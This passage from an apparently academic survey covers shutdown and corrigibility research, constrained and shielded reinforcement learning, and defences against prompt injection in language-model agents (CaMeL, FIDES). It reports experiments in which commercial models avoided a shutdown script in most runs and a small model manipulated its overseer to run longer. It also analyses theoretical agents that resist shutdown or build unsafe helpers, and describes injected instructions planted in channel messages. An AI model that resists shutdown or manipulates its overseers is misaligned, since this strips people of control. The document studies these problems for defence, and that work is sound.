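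The result concerns the ranking of all policies, not just the best one. For any policy that never randomises and depends only on the current state, some reward makes it optimal. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also compare imperfect ones correctly.

With A locked, a penalty of 20 is more than enough to make the disk agent's best policy safe, since that policy is to stop at once. But the penalised reward can still rank an unsafe policy above a safe one. A policy that deletes C and then stops is safe but pointless, and it earns −1. A policy that deletes B with a probability of 1% and otherwise stops is unsafe, but it earns an average of 0.01 × (9 − 20), or −0.11. A training process that had to choose between these two would move towards the unsafe policy.

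Skalse and Abate also consider requirements about what the agent could do, such as always being able to return to its starting state. For any particular environment, there is a reward that expresses this requirement, but no single reward expresses it in all environments. The reward therefore depends on the environment, much as M depends on ε. A designer who knows the environment can often find a suitable reward, but may have to find another when the environment changes.

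Researchers also disagree about how much a single reward can achieve. In *Reward is Enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward can account for intelligence and its associated abilities. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley argued that a single numerical reward is not sufficient for aligning artificial general intelligence. Both claims could be true, because an agent can become very capable by maximising a reward that fails to express its designer's limits.

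### Absolute rules under risk

A risk limit of zero forbids every useful act if all of them carry some risk, as in the disk agent example. If even doing nothing is risky, no policy can satisfy the limit. Massiani and colleagues accept that zero risk is the wrong definition of safety for such systems and suggest allowing a limited amount of risk instead.

Moral philosophers have discussed the same problem. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006) asked how a theory that absolutely forbids intentionally killing an innocent person should treat uncertainty. In their main case, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, but we do not know whether he is doing it on purpose. A rule that forbids any risk of killing an innocent person would never let us shoot. On one alternative, which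 they call the threshold view, the rule applies only if we are certain enough that the act is of the forbidden kind.

A threshold on each act can allow a high total risk when there are many acts. Suppose the disk agent may delete a file if the chance that the file has no backup is below 2%. If it deletes 100 files and the chance is 1% for each, every deletion is allowed. But if the risks are independent, the chance that it destroys at least one file without a backup is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This would break the 2% threshold if it applied to all the deletions together.

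*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) describes the threshold view as one possible attitude for theories with such prohibitions. An individualist could defend it by arguing that the rule protects each person separately, so small risks to different people do not add up to a violation. For the disk, this makes sense if each file belongs to a different owner who has accepted a 1% risk, but less sense if the files are parts of one database and losing any of them makes the rest unreadable.

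A CMDP can limit the total risk instead. If the expected number of lost files in a run must be at most 0.02, the agent can delete two of these files but not a third. If a restart counts as a new run, though, the agent can keep deleting files by restarting after every two. Discounting also weakens the limit on later losses. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.01, a policy that is certain to destroy a file after 44 steps is within the limit, since 0.9⁴⁴ is less than 0.01. A limit of zero avoids this problem, because a violation at any step makes the discounted cost greater than zero.

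Besanson's hard constraints avoid some of these difficulties because the gate tests a condition that the system can determine before it acts, such as whether the backup log lists the file. The rule can therefore be absolute without forbidding every deletion, though the test can still give the wrong answer.

### SARC in simulation

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task with 1,000 orders per run and 50 random seeds. A hard constraint required approval for orders above €50,000. A soft constraint called for slower spending once the total over 24 hours reached €475,000, and an escalation constraint sent orders from new suppliers to a human. Besanson made the agent's reward the total amount it spent, to create pressure to break the rules. The table shows averages per run for SARC and four alternatives.

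| Arrangement | Large orders without approval | Times over the spending limit | New suppliers without review | Cases sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit after the fact | 26.8 | 949.8 | 132.3 | 0 |
| Filter on the agent's output | 19.4 | 947.4 | 132.7 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow rules | 0 | 935.6 | 129.0 | 0 |
| Rules in a general policy engine | 0 | 937.1 | 0 | 133.8 |
| SARC | 0 | 98.8 | 0 | 160.2 |

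SARC, the workflow rules and the policy engine all had no hard violations. All three checked large orders before placing them, and the simulation assumed that these checks were always right. The main difference was in the soft constraint, where SARC had 89.5% fewer overages than the policy engine because only the SARC version slowed later spending after the agent crossed the limit. Besanson expects that a policy engine with the same response would do about as well, and presents the result as evidence for declaring such responses explicitly. SARC also needs people to review 160 cases for every 1,000 orders, which takes 16 hours at the six minutes per case that he assumed.

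Besanson says the simulation does not predict how SARC would perform in real purchasing or in fields such as medicine. He assumed the enforcement delays, including 21 milliseconds per step for SARC, rather than measuring them. He did not compare SARC with agents trained to respect constraints or test it against prompt injection.

In a further test with imperfect checks, an average of 3.66 large orders per run went through without approval when the check missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time. Besanson concludes that the remaining violations depend on enforcement errors and not on how often the environment offers a chance to break the rule. But the test varied only the error rates, not the number of chances. The result is close to 3.9, which is the 26.8 violations under the after-the-fact audit multiplied by the combined error rate of 14.5%. If that pattern holds, an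 agent that attempts twice as many forbidden orders will get about twice as many through.

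## Safety in the agent's preferences

The purchasing agent in Besanson's simulation always had a reason to break the rules. Several researchers have instead tried to describe an agent that has no such reason, usually with shutdown as the test case. An agent can achieve more of almost any goal by continuing to run, so a capable agent may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive.

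In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it. It must not deceive or manipulate them, it should repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it, and any agents it creates must be corrigible too. They rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button. A penalty gives the agent a reason to search for methods the definition of deception does not cover, as the disk agent does when it overwrites B instead of deleting it. They thought designers should not build a system that runs such a search, even if the designers expect the search to fail.

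### Utility indifference

In the model that Soares and colleagues use, an agent acts, observes whether somebody has pressed its shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers supply a utility function U_N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. They need to combine the two into a single function that meets five requirements:

- After a press, the agent has a reason to shut down.
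- It has no reason to prevent a press.
- It has no reason to cause a press.
- It has a reason to create other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. It works only if the reward for shutting down is the right size. Suppose clearing the disk is worth 8 to the disk agent, and there is a 50% chance that the operator will press the button first. The agent can give up 1 unit of U_N to mislead the operator, either lowering that chance to 10% or raising it to 90%. The table shows the agent's expected utility.

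| Reward for shutting down | Leave the operator alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 8.3 | 18.7 |

Soares and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in general. If the reward for pressing the shutdown button is too low, the agent will accept a loss to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to cause one, perhaps by doing something alarming. The right reward also changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

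Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator, and pointed out that the AI would only have to take control of the detonator or the person. His alternative was to make the AI indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives an additional amount after a press, which depends on its first action a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

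The agent now expects the same utility whether or not the shutdown button is pressed, whatever it does first. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down after a press and never gives up any utility under U_N to make a press more or less likely. But they found two ways it fails.

One concerns the agents it creates. Suppose the disk agent is writing a helper program, and making the helper obey the button would reduce the value of normal work from 8 to 7.9. A helper that ignores the button lowers U_S by 1,000, but f cancels the loss. The agent therefore expects 8 from the unsafe helper and 7.9 from the safe one, so it writes the unsafe one.

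The other is that, before any press, the agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the coin has landed heads in every case without a press, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm. More seriously, an agent that cannot reach its button might commit to doing damage whenever U_N turns out low, so that people will press the button.

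Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second failure, but they considered the first almost inherent in the method. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that meet all five requirements and a sixth. It also describes an agent that provably meets the original five but is still less corrigible than its designers would like, so the list may be incomplete.

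### Deference derived from uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is given no utility for shutting down. Its only aim is to maximise a human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. It can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Because the human knows more than the robot about what she wants, the robot can learn from her decision.

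Suppose an act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, she allows the act only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is perfectly rational, and strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad.

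In this approach, the robot's basic aim is to serve the human. Its willingness to be switched off follows from that aim, so that willingness can disappear. Suppose the robot is certain that an act is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops good acts 5% of the time. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 9.5, while acting without it is worth 10, so the robot bypasses her.

The robot stops deferring before it is certain that the act is good. Let p be the probability that the act is good, and suppose the human errs 5% of the time, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 10.5p − 1 and acting is worth 30p − 20, so the robot stops deferring once p exceeds about 97.4%. A robot that keeps learning about the human may well pass that threshold.

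For a belief with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the general advantage of waiting over the next best option:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how quickly the human's chance of allowing the act rises with the act's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait. In the simulations, however, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more options.

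Sometimes the robot should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to irrational humans by giving them a random utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an agent with a good model of an imperfect human's preferences can serve them better than one that follows instructions literally. But an overconfident robot uses the same reasoning to justify not deferring to a competent adult.

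The game also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if there are others, the robot may disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. Soares and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that the agent may be uncertain about the wrong thing. If its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it may be unsure which drugs work best, but it will resist anybody who tries to stop it from drugging people.

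Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about deference when the stakes are high, because an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic. A simple calculation is consistent with this view. If a robot is 99% sure that an act is worth +10 but sees a 1% chance that it is worth −2,000, the expected value of acting is −10.1, while that of waiting for a human to decide is about 8.4, even if the human errs 5% of the time. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects agents to resist in such cases must defend the assumption that they will care very little about human preferences. This is a fair reply to a general prediction of disaster, but a designer who relies on it has to make sure that the agent cares about those preferences and treats the request as evidence.

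### Ranked utilities

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the aim of serving human preferences but includes in every act a variable for whether the agent shuts down. The human's preferences about the task must not depend on her preferences about shutdown. With a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, aims for a similar ranking with ordinary numbers. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, four of which are primitive safety components. The weights below are an example that meets his conditions.

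| Component | What it rewards | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Proposing an act and waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | α₁ = 10 |
| Switch access | Not changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 | α₂ = 7 |
| Truthfulness | Sending only true messages | −1 or 1 | α₃ = 6 |
| Low impact | Not changing how well a list of other goals is doing | −1 to 0 | α₄ = 5 |
| Task | Ordinary usefulness | −B to B, with B = 1 | α₅ = 1 |

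One condition is α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, which holds here because 10 > 9.5. The other conditions protect truthfulness and low impact in the same way. The example assumes that the smallest impact penalty is 0.5. Nayebi proved that in a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages and has the least possible impact. This holds even when the agent is certain of an act's value. If the act worth +10 counts as 1 on the task scale, the agent loses 0.05 by waiting for a judge who errs 5% of the time, but loses 20 in deference alone by acting without approval.

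The ranking holds only while task rewards stay within the bound B. With these weights, the agent loses at most 32 by acting without approval (20 for deference, 7 for switch access and 5 for impact). If somebody makes the task reward 20 times larger, an act can be worth up to 40 more than shutting down, and the agent may bypass the human. As with a finite penalty, the designer has to cap the task reward or recalculate the weights.

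Nayebi also proved that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a class where one action replaces all later rewards with a very high constant. But his agent adds its five components into a single number, and his later theorems assume that rewards stay within fixed bounds, which such an action would violate. The protection therefore comes from what the components reward and from the assumption of bounded rewards, not from the number of components.

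Deference does not guarantee good results, either. In one of Nayebi's examples, an act is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent behaves corrigibly and still does harm. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever its act looks worse than shutting down.

When an agent's values are ranked, a high-ranked value can end up deciding every choice. Nayebi avoids this for the top-ranked value, deference, because the agent always knows whether it is waiting for approval, and waiting scores the same on deference whatever the agent proposes. The problem arises with the low-impact value. Deleting file A changes the disk even if the operator has approved it, and if one of the other goals is to keep A, the penalty outweighs anything the agent can gain from the task. The agent may then do best by choosing the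 true message most likely to make the operator refuse. Soares and colleagues saw a similar danger in telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

Nayebi's second theorem allows for components that the agent has learned imperfectly. With the example weights, the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most 3.2ε, where ε combines the planning error with four times the error in the learned utility. If ε is 0.01, the failure rate can be up to 3.2%. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in any possible situation. A low mean-squared error doesn't guarantee such a limit, because a model can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a rare case.

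The guarantee is much weaker over several rounds, because a future gain can outweigh a present violation unless the agent discounts the future heavily. Nayebi puts the highest workable discount factor γ at 1/3 or less, but his conditions imply a stricter limit. The margin that protects low impact is smaller than α₄, and it must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. That sum is greater than 4.5α₄, so γ must be below 1/10, which means a reward two steps away counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one. He suggests capping rewards when γ is larger, but capping the task reward does not help, because the four safety weights alone make the sum too large.

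The bound on failures also grows with the number of rounds. With γ just under 1/10, it multiplies the error by more than a billion after ten rounds, so it is informative only if the error is almost zero. Nayebi's bound on the benefit to people over several rounds holds only if every safe round earns the maximum B and there is no error.

The theorem also covers agents that the first agent creates, but only because Nayebi defines the action of creating an agent so that the new one inherits all five components. If an attacker overwrites those components, no general method can decide whether the altered agent will ever misbehave, so Nayebi proposes checking whether it misbehaves within a limited number of steps.

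### No preference about how long to run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025, last revised July 2026) makes a gap in the agent's preferences the primitive component. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a trace. The agent prefers some traces to others of the same length but has no preference between traces of different lengths.

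Lacking a preference in this sense differs from utility indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a slight improvement to one makes it choose that one every time, whereas an agent with a gap in its preferences may go on choosing at random. The designer therefore doesn't have to keep two utilities equal as the agent's prospects change.

An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be dangerous. But Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so it gives every length some probability whatever it does. He also assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. In his example, a customer who has no preference among the flavours on an ice-cream wheel will not bribe the seller to bias the spin. He uses this assumption and a version of Preferences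 Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) for uncertain outcomes to prove Neutrality, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between shorter and longer runs.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it gives up one paperclip but is more likely to run for longer.

| Choice | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
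|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of time it might run, finds that allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, and allows it. Its designers do not have to give it good goals before it will allow shutdown.

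The reasoning resembles a well-known mistake. Suppose somebody demands $10 to protect your car. The mistake is to refuse just because you would rather keep the money whether or not your windscreen is smashed, which ignores that paying makes a smashed windscreen less likely. Thornley answers that a driver prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one, whereas his agent has no corresponding preference for a longer run.

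The proof covers only cases where resisting is worse for at least one length and better for none. If the agent could turn the shutdown button into an extra paperclip, resisting would be better for both lengths and a neutral agent would resist. With further conditions, Thornley proves a stronger result called Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of different lengths.

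Thorstad objects that an agent often should prefer a longer run because it can do more good with the time. In his example, an agent on a small grid runs for two steps, or five if it presses a button, and can reach the second of two coins only in the longer run. A neutral agent presses the button half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. In practice, this loss matters little if an operator can give the disk agent another hour, but more if nobody is available to do so.

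Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained agents to behave this way. Each agent faced the same situation 32 times, and the reward for a run shrank the more often the agent had already chosen that run's length. In new grids, agents trained from scratch with two standard algorithms scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing each length equally often. These agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, by 11% and 18%.

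The team also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 text prompts. Before training, Qwen chose the longer run 99.5% of the time and Llama 78.9%. After training, both chose it about half the time on new tasks. Another 500 prompts tested Neutrality by letting the models give something up to make a longer run more likely. The average probability of doing so fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. In an earlier experiment, the share of cases in which a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to gain a longer run fell from 91% to 47%.

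Thornley's theorem requires these last probabilities to be zero, so it does not apply to either model. The controls suggest that Qwen had learned roughly the intended rule, since it still tended to influence shutdown when that improved its score for every length. Llama tended to avoid doing so even then, so it had learned something closer to never influencing shutdown.

POST does not ensure that an agent's creations are shutdownable. In an online discussion of the experiments, one of the researchers conceded that a POST agent would create other agents if this looked good enough for every possible trajectory length. He argued, however, that exact copies would also be neutral, that making capable agents without the property would probably require a training process that people could notice, and that the agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing. These points make the problem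 less likely, but the theorem does not rule it out.

### Shutdown in models nobody trained for it

Commercial language models have none of these preference structures built in. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over everything else, Grok 4 avoided it in 2% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated shutdown avoidance in three models by explaining how to comply, and also by giving a reason for the shutdown.

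Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance. That seems right, but it also means that a sentence in the prompt can change the behaviour, so the behaviour gives little reason to assume any of the fixed preferences in the theorems.

Such tests also do not check whether an agent tries to prevent shutdown requests. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for adding shutdown requests to existing test runs, checks only whether an agent complies once a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score. The method also uses only goals that appear in the prompt, so it does not test goals that a model may have acquired in training. *The Veto Variable* describes a suggestion by Paul Christiano that training which rewards deference could produce stable corrigibility. If so, developers would not have to write the preference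 down, but they also could not prove from a specification that the agent has it.

### Boundaries between agents

Andrew Critch's essay series *Boundaries*, begun in 2022, argues that utility theory lacks a more basic concept, the boundary between an agent and the rest of the world. His examples include cell membranes, fences and national borders. The gap shows in bargaining theory, where a model must specify what each side gets if the talks fail. Utility functions alone do not determine this, and Critch suggests that boundaries could help, because each side would keep control of what lies inside its own.

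He divides the world into an agent's interior, its environment, and the boundary between them, which has one part through which the agent acts and another through which it perceives. The boundary is intact to the extent that the interior and the environment affect each other only through those two parts. David Dalrymple has proposed using boundaries in safety specifications, so that an AI system would have to respect people's boundaries even if nobody could give it a complete account of their values.

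Neither of them offers a shutdown guarantee comparable to the theorems above, and the concept of a boundary does not settle the test case by itself. It forbids an agent to tamper with its operator's brain but allows the agent to lie to her, because the definition permits influence through her eyes and ears. Pressing the shutdown button also crosses the agent's own boundary, unless the designer places the button on the operator's side. Boundaries are easier to apply to the disk. A boundary around the owner's files would forbid overwriting B as well as deleting it, though somebody would still have to decide which files the agent may touch.

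## Limiting the actions and data an agent can use

A designer who cannot rely on an agent's preferences can instead limit what the agent can do. The delete command that works only on files with backups is a simple case, because a single action would cause the harm immediately. In other cases, the harm can only be prevented well in advance, as when a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) handles such cases with a shield, a component that calculates in advance which states still leave the agent a way to stay safe and keeps the agent within them.

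### Calculating a shield

Suppose file B has no backup, and the disk agent can copy it to tape, move it to the trash or wait. The agent cannot take files out of the trash, and a clean-up program empties the trash at an unpredictable time. The rule is that B must never be lost.

| State | Where B is | Where each action leads | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the disk only | Back up: 2. Trash: 3. Wait: 1 | Back up, wait |
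| 2 | On the disk and on tape | Trash: 4. Wait: 2 | Trash, wait |
| 3 | In the trash only | Wait: 3 or 5 | None |
| 4 | On tape, no longer on the disk | Wait: 4 | Wait |
| 5 | Lost | Wait: 5 | None |

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment may do anything the model permits, and the agent loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The solution procedure starts with every state except 5 and repeatedly removes any state in which no action is certain to stay within the set. It removes state 3, because the clean-up program may empty the trash at any step. States 1, 2 and 4 each have an action that is certain to lead to one of these three states, so the procedure stops there. They form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if it is certain to stay within that region.

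In state 1, the shield therefore forbids moving B to the trash, although B would still exist one step later. A check that tested only whether the next action destroys B would allow the move. Weld and Etzioni's planner would also allow it if its rule protected only the file's existence.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield won't open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since the tank could fill before the valve is allowed to close again. This limit follows from the rules and the model of the tank, so nobody had to specify it.

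They also proved that a shield forbids no more actions than necessary. It rules out an action only if some environment that fits the model could cause a violation after that action. A vague model fits more environments, so its shield is more restrictive.

### Before the choice or after it

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. This amounts to a new Markov decision process without the unsafe actions, so the constraint becomes part of the agent model. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces unsafe choices, so it is a run-time check. Both use the same winning region and prevent the same losses, but a learning agent has different experiences with each.

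Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, and moving B to the trash adds 10 and ends the run. Without a shield, the agent learns to trash B at once, because that earns 9 and backing it up first earns 8. With a preemptive shield, the only choices in state 1 are backing up and waiting, and the agent soon learns to back up B and then trash it.

With a post-posed shield, the agent can still choose the trash in state 1. Suppose the shield always replaces that choice with a backup. The agent then loses 1, moves to state 2 and can earn 9 there. The designer has to decide how to score the choice that the shield overruled. If the agent records the reward it received, choosing the trash in state 1 is worth 8, the same as choosing the backup, so the agent may learn to choose the trash twice. The shield keeps that policy safe, but without it the agent would lose B.

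The designer can instead record a punishment for the overruled choice. This discourages the agent from repeating it, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still make unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training. An agent trained with a preemptive shield also has to keep it, because the agent has never tried the trash in state 1 and has learned nothing about it.

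In their experiments, a shielded simulated car never crashed while learning to drive around a block, but an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also learned sooner how to run the water tank. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's score. The form of the shield mattered more in a grid world with a moving opponent. There, the agent found the best route only when it ranked three actions, the shield picked the first safe one, and the agent was not punished for the actions the shield rejected.

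### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the methods that give hard safety guarantees during both training and use into three groups. Suppose a robot can safely move at up to 2 metres per second in its current position.

- Action masking offers the agent only speeds from 0 to 2.
- Action replacement lets the agent ask for 5, then substitutes some other safe action, either a random one or one from a fallback controller, such as braking to 0.
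- Action projection lets the agent ask for 5 and substitutes the closest safe action, which is 2.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two standard control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small four-rotor aircraft, using five learning algorithms. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. Adding a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training further. Such a penalty had the opposite effect in Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world, so its value probably depends on the task.

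*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still relies on this benchmark for the claim that replacement works best. It adds that replacement and projection often need less computation than masking, because they have to find only one safe action instead of all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) identifies a weakness of projection that it calls action aliasing. If projection changes requests for 3 and 5 metres per second to 2, both earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell from the reward which request was closer to being safe. The paper compares treating projection as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy. The same safeguard can therefore count as outside or inside the agent, depending on how the designer sets up the learning problem.

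### What a shield needs

These guarantees hold only if the agent starts in a state that has a verified safe action and every verified action leads only to states that also have one. The designer therefore needs a model that covers everything relevant to safety that could happen, and must ensure that every state the shield permits has at least one safe action.

The two requirements can conflict. Suppose the clean-up program can also erase files directly from the disk. If the model leaves this out, B may disappear in state 1 while the agent waits, as the shield allows. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield, so its guarantee does not cover this case. If the model includes it, state 1 is no longer in the winning region, because the program might erase B before the agent finishes the backup. The model is now accurate, but an agent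 that starts in state 1 has no action that is certain to be safe.

According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers in practice often weaken the requirement so that unavoidable harm caused by others does not count as a violation. Rules can also leave an agent with a safe action that doesn't help it do its task. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore's driving handbooks, which suggest leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked car and prohibit crossing a double white line. If a car is badly parked on a narrow road with such a line, a shield that enforces both rules forces a self-driving car to stop behind it.

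*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the work of building the model. Its software derives the model from a simulated grid world and calculates the shield once, before training starts. The designer can also set a risk threshold instead of excluding all risk. The software can derive the model because it has access to the simulation's rules, but nobody has a comparable model of everything that might arrive in an email inbox.

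### Separating the plan from the data in CaMeL

Designers of language-model agents that read emails and web pages have therefore pursued the narrower goal of keeping untrusted text from controlling what the agent does. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models.

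*CaMeLoT* illustrates CaMeL with a three-line program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and tells him about a meeting at 3pm. The system works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model does not see the channel's messages.
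3. A quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. It has no tools, so hidden instructions cannot make it send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs a check on the tool, its arguments and their labels, which allows or denies the call.

Suppose an attacker posts a message telling the agent to delete every file. The program contains no deletion step, so no files are deleted. If the attacker instead posts a false address for Bob, the program would run as planned and send the attacker the message meant for Bob. Separating the two models does not prevent this. A check that uses the address's label to require a trusted recipient does, but it also blocks Bob's real address, which comes from the same channel.

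*The LLMbda Calculus* estimates how much each part of the design contributes by sorting 144 combinations of banking tasks and attacks into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file access that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so separating the plan from the data is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the program could do what the attacker wants, so the labels have to stop the attack.

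### Hiding data from the planner in FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before any tool runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, in which the model instead chooses one tool call at a time and can use earlier results. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, it may influence everything the model decides afterwards, so FIDES has to label those decisions untrusted too.

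FIDES avoids this by storing an untrusted result in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can forward three emails without reading them by passing the variable to the messaging tool. One security policy requires that any decision to take a consequential action come from a trusted conversation. Another allows the agent to send information only to people who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

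Some tasks need more than this, such as creating a calendar event if any of the user's emails requests a meeting. FIDES can use a quarantined model to check for such a request and restrict its answer to yes or no. An attacker can change the answer but cannot fit an instruction into it. The designer may then decide to let the agent create an event based on this single bit of untrusted information. A second query extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

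Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. Each test combines a task with an attack hidden in the data the agent reads, and code checks whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off. With the checks on, no attack succeeded, after the researchers excluded three that they considered misjudged or harmless. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

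| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Hiding data let the agent complete some of the tasks that the checks had prevented, except in travel, where the checks allowed most tools anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The test did not include the restricted yes-or-no answers. The labelling also favoured FIDES, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, whereas someone labelling a company's real data would have to guess which fields an attacker can reach.

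### Task success with newer models

*The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with its label checks off and 38% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 71% and 38%. The checks blocked every attack in the runs that finished. There are only 16 banking tasks, so the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points.

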